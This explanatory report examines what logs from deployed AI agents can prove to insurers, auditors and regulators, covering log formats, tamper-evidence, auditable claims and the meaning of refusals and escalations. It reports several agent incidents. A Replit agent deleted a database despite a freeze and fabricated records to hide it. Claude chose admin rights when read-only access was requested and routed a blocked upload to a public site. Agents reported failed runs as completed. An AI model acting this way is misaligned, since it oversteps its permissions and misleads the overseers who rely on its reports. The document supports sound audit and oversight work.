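# What runtime logs from deployed AI agents can prove to insurers, auditors and regulators

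## What do deployed agents log, and who outside the company needs to rely on it?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task using software tools, for example to look up an order, send an email or change a database. The company that deploys it, called its operator, usually makes claims about it to people outside the company, such as that a person approves every payment, that the system logs every action, or that the agent refuses dangerous requests. Much of the evidence for these claims is in runtime telemetry, the records that software produces while the agent works. Telemetry covers what the agent did with real people's orders and money, while other evidence, such as configuration files and test results, shows what it could do or what it did in a trial.

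Insurers, auditors, regulators and business customers all have reasons to want this evidence, but most of the difficulty arises because none of them controls the systems that produce it. A log that has not been altered since it was written can still have gaps, and its entries can be false even if none are missing. Even a complete and accurate log may do very little to help an insurer predict next year's losses.

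### The agent loop

An imaginary retailer has an AI support agent that handles 100,000 cases a quarter, or about 1,100 a day. The agent can refund up to $200 without approval. For a larger refund it needs a grant, which is a recorded permission to take stated actions. Grants come from an authorization server, the system that issues and stores permissions, and it issues one only after a member of staff has approved the refund. The retailer tells outsiders that a person approves every refund above $200.

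Suppose a shopper wants $340 back for a broken coffee machine. The model in this agent only produces text, so the software that runs it, called the harness, must move any money.

1. The harness sends the model the shopper's message, the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of the tools it may use.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with stated arguments. Here it asks to look up the order. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, runs the tool and returns the result to the model.
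3. The model now asks for a refund of $340. The rules block it, because the amount is above $200 and no grant exists. The model receives a rejection message where the result would have been.
4. The model asks for approval. An employee signs in to the authorization server and approves, and the server issues a grant.
5. The model repeats its request with the grant attached. The harness checks it, calls the payment system, returns the result and writes a log entry. The model then tells the shopper that the money is on its way, and the loop ends because that reply contains no tool call.

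The harness should log the earlier steps too, including the blocked attempt. If an average case takes five tool calls, the retailer logs half a million of them a quarter, far more than anyone will read.

Commercial agents follow this pattern. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the same cycle for developers who build on its agent software, and adds that a model whose tool call is denied typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. GitHub describes its command-line agent similarly, with the program around the model as the orchestrator and an event log that records the start and end of each call to the model as a pair of entries.

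### What an entry contains

The harness's entry for the coffee machine refund might look like this:

```
{"event_id": "e-48210377",
 "case": "c-61904",
 "time": "2026-08-14T10:02:14Z",
 "agent": "support-agent/3.2",
 "tool": "issue_refund",
 "args": {"order": "o-88121", "amount_usd": 340},
 "grant": {"id": "g-2076", "issuer": "auth.retailer.example"},
 "chat_sha256": "7be0...c4",
 "outcome": "success"}
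```

The first two fields identify the event and tie it to the other events in the same case. The next fields give the time, the agent and its version, the tool, and the arguments that determine the action's effect, here the order and the amount of money. The grant field points to a permission that the authorization server should also have on file. The long string after "chat_sha256" is a hash, a kind of fingerprint, that stands in for the conversation so the entry doesn't have to contain the shopper's words. The last field gives the result the tool reported.

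This entry is invented, but it resembles the sample records constructed in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) for an agent that emails documents. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) sketches a similar entry, with extra fields for the person the agent acts for and the earlier event that prompted the action. In that design, the user's software, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records, and shared identifiers link them.

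Real logs often contain less. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can export an event for each permission decision, showing whether the request was accepted or rejected and whether a person, a rule or a script decided. It can export another for each completed tool call, showing how long the call took, whether it succeeded and the size of its input in bytes. Other events record model refusals and changes of permission mode. Operators have to switch the export on, and metrics, log events and traces are enabled separately. Even then, the software leaves out prompt text and tool arguments unless the operator changes another setting. For tools the operator has connected itself, the permission event gives the name only as "mcp_tool".

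Anthropic's kit for building other agents emits the same data, so a support agent built with it under the default content settings would log accepted calls, timings and byte counts, but not the $340. The default makes sense for privacy, but the retailer's claim depends on that amount, so the retailer has to decide to log it before anything goes wrong.

No settled format forces that decision. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines shared names for telemetry fields in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. These cover the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, and tool execution. The conventions still had "Development" status in April 2026, and they too make the chat history and system instructions opt-in.

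The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has several drafts in circulation. One from September 2026 sets seven minimum audit fields. Zhao points out that these include the action requested but omit its arguments, such as an email's recipient. A retailer could therefore meet that minimum for every refund without logging the amounts. Munoz (2026), in *WIMSE Authorization Evidence*, found that a related draft on agent authentication specifies audit fields but defines no signed record of the authorization decision itself. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposed a complete log format with mandatory fields for identity, action and outcome. Munoz's and Sharif's proposals, like Kuehlewind and Birkholz's, are individual drafts whose printed expiry dates passed between September and November 2026.

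### Who has to rely on the log

An insurer has to decide whether to cover the retailer's agent, what premium to charge and, after a loss, whether to pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk is in "silent coverage", meaning older cyber and liability policies that neither mention agents nor charge for them. The lead author works for a company that sells insurance standards for AI agents, so he has an interest in the figure looking large, though his co-authors include people from several big insurers and brokers.

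An insurer may want to exclude losses that began with a failure at the company supplying the model. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers can't enforce such an exclusion without logs good enough to reconstruct the incident. If the retailer's agent pays out $400,000 in mistaken refunds over a weekend, someone has to establish whether the model failed, the permission rule was missing or an employee approved the refunds.

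A log of tool calls would not capture some losses at all. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist, and a tribunal held the airline liable and ordered it to honour the discount. Because the chatbot's words caused the damage, an insurer handling a claim like that needs some evidence of the conversation itself, which is the part operators are least willing to share.

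An auditor has the narrower job of determining whether a stated control worked over a stated period. For the retailer, that means checking whether every refund above $200 between July and September had a grant before the money moved. The auditor doesn't judge whether $200 is a sensible limit. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, reduce an outsider's inquiry to what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They give the example of an agent that sends an email after a policy check has blocked its first version. If the log contains only the final email, the auditor cannot tell whether it was an ordinary action or a retry that got around the rule.

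A regulator must judge whether the company met a legal duty. The duty may concern consumer refunds or personal data, or it may be a duty to keep logs, such as the one the EU's AI Act imposes for high-risk systems. Regulators can often compel disclosure, which other outsiders mostly cannot, but this doesn't help if nobody recorded the event.

Business customers also need to rely on the logs. Suppose the retailer offers to handle support for smaller brands that sell through its site. Each brand has to decide whether to buy the service and trust the agent with its shoppers and money, usually based on a sales document and a questionnaire. Zhao advises buyers to ask which records exist, who writes each one and whether the buyer, or an auditor it appoints, can obtain them.

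Insurers and auditors can tolerate different amounts of error. An insurer works with rates, so if it knows that roughly one entry in a thousand goes missing at random, it can allow for that in the premium. An auditor is testing a claim about every case, so a single $340 refund without a grant disproves it, and one missing entry out of 100,000 cases may be that refund.

### Why the operator will not hand over everything

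The retailer has good reasons not to give outsiders the full record of every prompt, message and tool result, even though that would be the simplest solution. Support conversations contain names, addresses and complaints, sometimes about health or debt. The system prompt may include the retailer's rules for spotting fraudulent returns, which would help fraudsters, and tool results may reveal supplier prices or terms that the retailer must keep secret under contract. Kuehlewind and Birkholz add that even a log stripped of content can reveal sensitive information. An identifier that follows one task across several services lets each of them link a person's activities, and the pattern of linked events shows roughly how large a workflow is and how it is organized.

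The alternative is to take the retailer's word for it, but the retailer has a financial interest in the answer. It pays a lower premium if its controls sound strong, and it collects on a claim if the incident falls within its insurance policy. It may also be sincere but wrong, because the manager who writes "a person approves every refund above $200" has probably read the company's policy but never checked the authorization server. Trout and colleagues compare two surveys. In one, nearly half of the underwriters questioned at Lloyd's of London thought that their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In the other, only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the size of the gap means little, but the results give underwriters no reassurance about their policyholders' controls.

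A log from the retailer's own harness is better than an assurance alone, because it is specific and others can compare it with other records, but it is still the retailer's account of itself. Kuehlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's records of itself are useful telemetry, but hold that they cannot give a third party non-repudiation, meaning evidence that the responsible party cannot later disown.

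### How a log comes to be false

The most ordinary cause of a gap in the logs is a fault. Anthropic warns that if the script supplying an export's login details fails, the operator's monitoring system receives nothing from that session until the script works again. The agent can keep working in the meantime. Other faults are harder to see. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left some of the model's tool calls out of records that otherwise looked orderly. Such gaps are unintentional and can affect any entry, including those that would have helped the operator.

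How far a compromised agent's log can be trusted depends on what the attacker controls. If a shopper hides instructions in a message that trick the model into issuing refunds, the harness is still sound and should log those refunds correctly. An attacker who takes over the machine running the harness could also tamper with the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for protecting agent logs, considers an intruder who can edit old entries, delete them, reorder them or show different histories to different readers. Good design can reveal changes to entries written before the break-in, but the proposal concedes that nothing can guarantee the truth of entries written after a full takeover.

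Agents can also produce false data with no attacker involved. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite an order to freeze all changes, then made up about 4,000 records to cover the loss. Because the fake records were in the business data, an outsider who checked the agent's log against that database would have been comparing it with data the agent had invented.

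A dishonest operator is the hardest case, because it owns the harness, the storage and usually the keys. The retailer might discover in September that 300 refunds above $200 went out without a grant, and delete their entries from the log before the auditor arrives. It might also program the harness never to write such entries. Zhao's formal model of an audit allows for omission but assumes that the audited party never records an action it did not take. That assumption is optimistic when money is at stake, since a retailer that can delete an entry can presumably also invent an approval.

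A safeguard against one of these causes may not protect against another. For example, keeping a copy of the log on a second machine helps against an intruder who controls only the first, but not against an operator who runs both.

### Hashes and signatures

Most schemes for protecting logs use two cryptographic tools. One is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters. The same data always gives the same string, changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Suppose the retailer sends the auditor the hash of its third-quarter log on 1 October and hands over the log in December. The auditor hashes the log again and compares the two strings, which will differ if someone has changed $340 to $190 since October. They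 will still match if the harness wrongly wrote $190 in the first place, because the error was already in the log when the retailer hashed it.

A digital signature links data to the holder of a private key, which the signer keeps secret. The signer uses this key to compute the signature from the data (in practice, from the data's hash), and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this data, but not that the data are true or that the signer handed over everything it had.

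In the example, the retailer holds the private key, so it can delete the 300 refunds and produce a valid signature for the shortened log. An auditor would catch the deletion if they had held the hash of the full log since 1 October, but not if they were appointed in December and received only the signed log.

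## When can a log settle a claim about an agent?

Even an auditor with every record could not check the retailer's claim that "a person approves every refund above $200", because the wording is incomplete. It does not specify what period the claim covers, whether one approval may cover several refunds, or whether two $170 refunds for the same coffee machine count as one refund of $340. If the auditor settles these points after reading the log, the retailer can argue for whichever interpretation favors it.

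Zhao therefore calls a claim about an agent auditable only when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict.

The retailer's claim might become: "Every refund above $200 that the support agent issued from 1 July to 30 September met version 4 of the refund policy." Version 4 would require a signed-in employee to approve a grant naming the order and the amount before the money moved. The records would be the harness's log, the authorization server's list of grants and the payment company's list of refunds. The new claim is narrower than the sentence in the sales document, so a customer who has read only that document may overestimate what the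 auditor checked.

An auditor can't use a log to test the claim "Our agent is safe", because the claim specifies no policy and so nobody can say which entry would prove it false. "The agent refuses dangerous requests" has the same problem until someone writes down what counts as dangerous. Even a written rule may be hard to check. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to structural policies, which a machine can check from fields such as an amount or a grant number. The framework doesn't cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because applying that rule requires interpreting what the agent wrote.

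Zhao adapted the definition from professional assurance work. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is an international standard for checking statements other than historical financial accounts. Under it, practitioners must first determine whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can expect to obtain the evidence they need. If either condition isn't met and the client can't fix the problem, they must decline the work unless the law requires them to do it.

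### Three verdicts

Zhao's decision rule for a claim that every action met a policy has three outcomes. The claim is contradicted when the records establish that an action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

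The third outcome predates AI agents. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) gave each basic statement about a log the value true, false or unknown, because real logs may be incomplete. Nian and colleagues apply a similar scheme to single actions and prove that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, the policy is undecidable however many events the log holds. For example, a retailer that kept its software's default settings, and so logged no refund amounts, could not use its log to check a policy that depends on those amounts.

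Even a log with all the required fields may not settle a claim. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 variants of three synthetic decision records, each variant with a single defect. An automatic format check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope were blank. Brandes designed further checks, but a false record passes those too, because checking whether a record is true requires evidence from outside it.

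### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with the example of a firm whose agent summarizes documents and emails them. Zhao constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the example explains the method but does not test it.

The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under the firm's policy, each of these emails needs a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient. The auditor can obtain the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through.

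In State A the auditor has only the configuration. It shows that the agent may email any address and that someone has set up an approval step. The auditor cannot settle the claim about March, because a configuration contains no emails.

In State B, the auditor checks one email from 4 March. The authorization server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged its delivery a second later. All three records show the same recipient and attachment hash, and the gateway computed the hash itself. This email met the policy, but the claim covers the whole month, so the auditor needs to find the same match for every other delivery.

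In state C, an attachment went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface but no grant. The gateway logged the delivery, and the server's log has no grant that covers it. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, this evidence contradicts the claim. Someone may well have clicked "yes" in the chat window, but the policy requires a grant, and the agent's own interface wrote the only record of the click.

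In State D, the agent's entry for an email lists no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Whether a grant covered the email is therefore undecidable, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should still report the lost log as a separate failing.

In State E the agent's log has a valid signature and passes its integrity checks. It lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it doesn't log, the log may be missing an entry, or a person may have used the account. The server has no grant matching the fourth email, but the email remains undecidable because the records don't show who sent it. Zhao suggests that the gateway also record which software sent each message.

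### Two histories, one log

Zhao uses a simple model to prove limits on what any decision rule can do. In the model, the operator writes its own log and may leave actions out, but it never records an action that did not happen. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record everything that passes through them, and the operator can't alter their records. When an independent writer logs an approval from a signed-in account, the model assumes that the account's holder gave it. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

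Suppose the retailer's log for the quarter lists 4,000 refunds above $200, each with a valid grant. In one history, those were all the refunds above $200. In another, the agent also issued a $340 refund without a grant, and the harness didn't log it. The log is identical in both histories, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". This is the same-records lemma, and it has three corollaries.

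The corollary on coverage generalizes the example. For any history in which the claim is true, there is another with an extra refund that has no grant and that the harness leaves out of the log. If every independent record is the same in both histories, the lemma applies, so the operator's own records can never support the claim by themselves. The payment company's list blocks this argument only if every refund has to go through that company, because then the extra refund would appear on the list. If the agent can also pay in store credit, it can make refunds that the list doesn't show.

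The second corollary is that supporting a claim of authorization requires an independent record that ties the approval to the arguments that determine the action's effect, here the order and the amount. Suppose the payment company's list is complete, but the server's entry for a grant gives the case number and no amount. The employee may have approved the $340 that the agent paid, or only $240. The records would look the same in both cases, so no sound rule can return "supported". The same holds if only the harness recorded the approval.

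Even then, the log doesn't show what the employee understood. Someone who approves hundreds of refund requests a day may stop reading them. Zhao warns that asking for approval of each action separately may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. Zhao prefers granting permission for a defined batch of actions, which an auditor can still check.

The last corollary separates integrity from completeness. If the harness never writes an entry for the $340 refund, both histories produce the same log. An auditor then cannot tell from the log which history happened, even if the signature is valid and the log matches a hash the auditor holds. Hash chains, which link each entry to the one before, have the same limit. Dai and colleagues also found this in experiments with false records.

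Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee that the claim is supported. Someone also has to establish, for instance, that no refund can bypass the payment company.

### If the assumptions fail

In practice, independent records can be wrong or incomplete. If the payment company's list has gaps, a refund could be missing from both records, and the auditor could wrongly find the claim supported. If the authorization server loses a grant and nobody notices, a legitimate refund looks like a violation. If employees share passwords, or the agent can use an employee's signed-in browser, the server may log an approval that no person gave.

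In the email case, the independent writers' logs also come from within the firm that made the claim. Its identity team exports the grant log, and its IT department exports the gateway's log. Those logs may be enough for a manager checking on the agent's developers, but an insurer has to consider whether the firm as a whole would mislead it. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as generally more reliable than evidence from inside alone. If the retailer downloads the payment company's list and forwards it, an auditor following the same standard should find out how the retailer received and stored the file, and either test it for changes or test the controls that would prevent them.

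The three corollaries don't depend heavily on the assumption that operators never invent actions. If operators could invent actions, more histories would fit the same records, so any claim that was undecidable would stay undecidable. The model also doesn't assume that operators are honest about approvals, so the authorization corollary requires an independent record of them.

A finding that the log contradicts a claim is more vulnerable to false entries. In State C, the gateway shows which account sent the email to the press address, but only the agent's own entry identifies the agent as the sender. If that entry could have been invented, the email would be as hard to attribute as the fourth email in State E. Companies seldom forge evidence against themselves, so an auditor can reasonably treat such an entry as an admission, though an intruder or a faulty harness could have written it.

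An operator that makes claims about rates would gain more from inventing entries. If 300 of 4,000 large refunds lacked a grant, the retailer's compliance rate was 92.5%. It could report 99% by adding 26,000 fictitious, compliant refunds to the log. Checking the log against the payment company's list would expose them, because no money was sent for those refunds.

### Why refuting a claim is easier than supporting it

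Zhao also proves that one exception can disprove a claim about every action. The records must show that the action took place, and the grant log must be complete for the relevant period and contain no grant that covers the action. Other records may be missing without affecting the result. A single $340 refund could therefore disprove the retailer's claim even if half the harness's log were missing.

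Supporting the claim that every refund was approved requires evidence about all 4,000 refunds and a reason to believe there were no others. Refuting it takes only one unapproved refund, a difference that comes from the word "every" and would exist for any kind of record. The difference is smaller than it first appears, though, because showing that nobody approved the $340 refund also requires a complete log of grants for the period in which someone could have approved it. If grants expire after a day, the auditor needs one day of complete records to refute the claim and a whole quarter to support it.

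Poor record-keeping can also lead to a better verdict. If the retailer has lost the grant log for the day of the $340 refund, the claim changes from contradicted to undecidable, which looks better in a report. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information.

### Five dimensions of auditability

Zhao's definition starts from a claim, while *Auditable Agents*, which Zhao also worked on, starts from the system and lists five things an auditor needs from its records.

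| Dimension | What the auditor needs to know | How Nian and colleagues measure it | How the retailer could fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the necessary fields that survive for each | The log lists a refund without its amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows, and how much is missing | The log leaves out the blocked first attempt |
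| Policy checkability | Whether the agent complied | Share of policies that the record can decide | Entries have no grant field |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | Share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started them | The log names the agent but not who it acted for |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone could have changed the record | Four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, signed | Staff can edit old entries |

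A system can fail on any one of the five dimensions while passing on the other four. Nian and colleagues call a system auditable when it passes a threshold on all five. The thresholds are to be set separately for each deployment, but they give no guidance on how to do so. They have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

For an outside party, the main difficulty is calculating the scores. Action coverage is the number of relevant actions in the record divided by the number that occurred, and an auditor can't get the second number from the log. If the log lists 3,999 of 4,000 large refunds, coverage is 99.975%, but an auditor who sees only the log will count 3,999 out of 3,999. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with phases, because their measure doesn't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. A log can also reach "signed",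 the top level of their integrity scale, with any number of refunds missing.

The framework is therefore more useful for designing a log or comparing two products than for deciding whether a claim is true. A buyer could use it to discover that a support agent doesn't record retries, which a test of one narrow claim might miss.

### What financial auditors do about missing entries

Financial auditors have long treated false entries and missing entries as separate problems. *AS 1105* distinguishes occurrence, which means that recorded transactions took place, from completeness, which means that the accounts include every transaction they should. For the retailer, an auditor would test occurrence by picking refunds from the harness's log and looking for them in the payment company's list. To test completeness, the auditor would start from the payment company's list and look for each refund in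 the log. A comparison in this second direction revealed State E.

An auditor might object that Zhao's test for support is stricter than anything the profession uses. PCAOB's *AS 1000* requires reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. Auditors usually examine a sample, and PCAOB's *AS 2315* justifies this by weighing the cost of examining everything against the harm from a wrong conclusion. In one of its examples, an auditor who can tolerate a failure rate of 5% and finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. If 5% of items did fail, a random sample of 60 would contain no failures only about 4.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60).

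A clean sample of 60 from the retailer's 4,000 large refunds is fairly good evidence that fewer than 200 (5%) lacked a grant, and this may be all an insurer needs to set a premium. It is poor evidence that every refund had a grant, because if only a single refund lacked one, the sample would miss it 98.5% of the time. The retailer could instead make a claim about the rate, but Zhao's verdicts don't cover such claims because they leave out sampling and materiality (how large an error must be to matter).

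However, sampling a log can't reveal entries that are missing from it. Suppose that 300 of the 4,000 refunds had no grant and that the retailer deleted their entries from the harness's log before the audit. A sample of 60 from the payment company's list would include at least one of them about 99% of the time, but a sample of any size from the harness's log would include none. *AS 2315* makes the same point about company accounts, and recommends sampling from a source that includes the omitted items, such as shipping documents when sales may be missing.

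Auditors also save less by sampling logs than by sampling paper records, because a computer can match 4,000 refunds against 4,000 grants in seconds. *AS 1105* lists effective automation as one reason to test every item. Sampling is still useful for checks that need a person, such as reading conversations to see whether the employee who gave approval had the facts.

The objection is stronger against the lemma itself. One conceivable history with a hidden refund blocks a verdict of "supported", however unlikely that history is, but an auditor would want to know how likely it is. An auditor who found that the agent's credentials work with only one payment company, and tested the controls on those credentials, could reasonably dismiss the possibility of hidden refunds. Zhao's method needs the same kind of judgment, since somebody must decide that the independent record is complete. The lemma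 rules out certainty from the operator's log alone, but a well-kept log can still be evidence.

Audit practice is harsher than Zhao's method when evidence is missing. If there is too little evidence for an opinion on the whole, PCAOB standards require the auditor to disclaim an opinion or withdraw, which is close to a verdict of "undecidable". For a single item in a sample, the Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, requires auditors to count the item as a failure of the control if they can perform neither the planned test nor a suitable alternative. Under the US standard, auditors should ordinarily do the same. The email in State D would then count against the firm that lost the log. Zhao's "undecidable" describes that email more accurately, but the auditors' rule gives the firm a reason to preserve its records.

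## What do tool calls, permission escalations, refusals and rollbacks each show?

Even if the retailer keeps every record, an outsider still has to work out what the records mean. Suppose the retailer sends its insurer a quarterly summary that lists 500,000 tool calls, 4,300 permission escalations, 5,200 refusals and 35 rollbacks. A permission escalation is a request for, or use of, more authority than the agent had when the task began. A rollback is an attempt to restore a system to its state before the agent acted. Each total could come from a careful agent or a dangerous one.

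### Tool calls

A tool call can involve three separate events. For example, the model issues a request for a $340 refund, the payment system carries it out, and the money reaches the shopper's card. The harness has direct evidence only of the request. Its evidence of the other two events comes from the tool's response, which may be wrong or never arrive.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) explains that when an action takes effect but its response is lost, the agent can't tell whether the action succeeded. If the retailer's agent then tries again, the log may show one failed refund and one successful one, even though the shopper received both, for a total of $680. The payment company's own identifier for each payment would reveal the duplicate. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that widely used agent benchmarks assume accurate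 responses, so a good score is weak evidence that an agent handles this problem well.

A request can also change on its way to the program that runs it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, replayed commands from the working sessions of six developers at one company. They replaced the program that would have run each command with one that only reported the text it received. On Windows, Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the 7,491 commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. In 535 of the 663 cases where the software merged double backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error. An ordinary log records the command as the model wrote it and the result, so it would not show the change. The fault depends heavily on the setup, since on Linux all 4,012 Claude Code and Codex commands from nine other developers arrived intact.

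The agent's own summary is no better evidence of the effect. In tests that Yang and colleagues designed to trigger such changes, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed. A misread result can also cause further damage. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Google's Gemini CLI coding agent misinterpreted a failed command in July 2025, and the errors that followed destroyed a user's files.

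Another party may also have a record of a tool call, depending on where the call went. The payment company has a record of each refund, but only the retailer's systems have a record of an order lookup. The model provider sees the requests but usually not their effects. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) could not determine whether the financial trades that Anthropic's models ordered took place.

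The recipient, amount and target matter because calls with the same tool name can differ greatly. A $20 refund to the card that paid for the order and a $2,000 refund to a stranger's card are both "issue_refund". But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* make recording a call's arguments and results opt-in. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a call by the chain of people and systems whose authority it uses, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope of the permission, the time and the evidence of where the request came from. If a log omits most of these details, an auditor can still use it to count calls, but not to judge whether they were appropriate.

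If the retailer's tool calls rose from 500,000 to 800,000, the cause might be a busy season, retries after timeouts, or an agent that had started reading orders unrelated to the shopper's case. Recording each call's case number, target and attempt number would distinguish these causes.

### Permission escalations

The total of 4,300 escalations combines several outcomes. Suppose the agent requested 4,300 grants, employees approved 4,050 and denied 250, and the agent used 4,000. The 50 approved grants may have gone unused because shoppers changed their minds. They are harmless if they expired, but a grant that stays valid leaves the agent with authority that nobody intended it to keep.

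The authorization server records each request and decision. The payment company can confirm that a refund went out under the retailer's credentials. But Surapani and colleagues stress that an agent may hold a valid credential and still lack authority for a particular action. The order and amount in the grant must also match those of the refund.

A high count of escalations may only mean that the retailer set a low limit, or it may mean that the agent keeps asking for more authority than its tasks need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check caught the mismatch. This case would look the same as a $340 refund that an employee turned down if the log recorded only "escalation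 requested, denied". The entry needs to record both the authority that the task required and the authority that the agent requested.

A low count of escalations is even harder to interpret, because an agent with broad standing permissions rarely needs to ask. If the retailer raised the agent's limit from $200 to $5,000, escalations would fall almost to zero while the agent paid out the same amount. In coding, for example, Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. An outsider therefore needs the permission settings in force on each date and a count of all large refunds, whether or not the agent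 had to ask for approval.

Data from coding agents support the concern that people stop reading what they approve. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the 97% could reflect good judgment. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may do better when their employer's money is at stake. Still, a log that recorded how many requests an employee had already handled that day would help an auditor decide how far to rely on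 an approval.

In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found coding agents more demanding to monitor agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, recommends that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. For example, an employee who approved forty refunds for broken coffee machines has not agreed to approve every such refund.

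### Refusals

The retailer's 5,200 refusals might break down as follows:

| Who declined | Number | Who else may have a record |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's permission rule, because no grant existed yet | 4,300 | Nobody |
| An employee, through the authorization server | 250 | The authorization server |
| The model, in its reply | 400 | Perhaps the model's provider |
| A filter that checks messages or actions | 150 | The filter's supplier, if it runs the filter |
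| The payment company | 100 | The payment company |

Most of the refusals are unrelated to danger. They occur because the retailer's agent attempts each large refund before asking for approval. If the retailer told the agent to ask first, there would be 4,300 fewer refusals, and the retailer's controls would be just as strong. The 250 denials by employees are also counted as escalations, so an insurer who added the refusal and escalation totals would count them twice.

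A model that refuses writes a message to the shopper and makes no tool call. The payment company and the authorization server receive no request, so neither can confirm the refusal. The model's provider may have processed the reply, but not if the retailer runs the model on its own machines. A denial by a service is much easier to check, because the service received the request and can log its own decision.

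What an agent does after a refusal matters as much as the refusal. A blocked agent usually tries another route, and Claude Code's automated check switches to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so twenty refusals may come from one task. The new route can also be worse than the first. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the check blocked it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites research on agents whose written refusals don't match the tool calls they execute, so a written refusal needs checking against the rest of the log.

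Some refusals are purely technical. Yang and colleagues built a tool that refuses any command it can't deliver unaltered, even a harmless one. Other refusals come from people, and practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* might reject one action while accepting the agent's general approach. A useful log entry would state who or what refused, which action was refused and why, and would include an identifier linking it to later attempts at the same goal.

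Even with those fields, refusals alone can't support the claim that the agent refuses dangerous requests. The 400 model refusals might be out of 401 dangerous requests or out of 4,000, because requests that the agent wrongly carried out appear in the log as ordinary successes. Somebody has to label the dangerous requests in a sample of all the conversations, including the successful ones.

### Rollbacks

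Suppose the agent changes the delivery address on the wrong order, and an employee starts a rollback. The first log entry for the rollback shows that it was attempted. A later entry marked "success" shows that the restore command finished. To verify that the order was restored correctly, someone must compare the order before the agent's change with the order after the restore.

Even a rollback that restores the original record exactly can lose data. If the shopper corrected her phone number between the agent's mistake and the rollback, restoring the whole record would erase the correction. Waghmare and Sufi showed this with text files. In all eight trials that included a later edit by a colleague, restoring a saved copy erased that edit, although the file then matched its original state exactly. A more selective method removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's edit when the two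 were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, it stopped and left the file unchanged. To show such a loss, a log would therefore need the record's state before the agent's action, just before the rollback and after the rollback.

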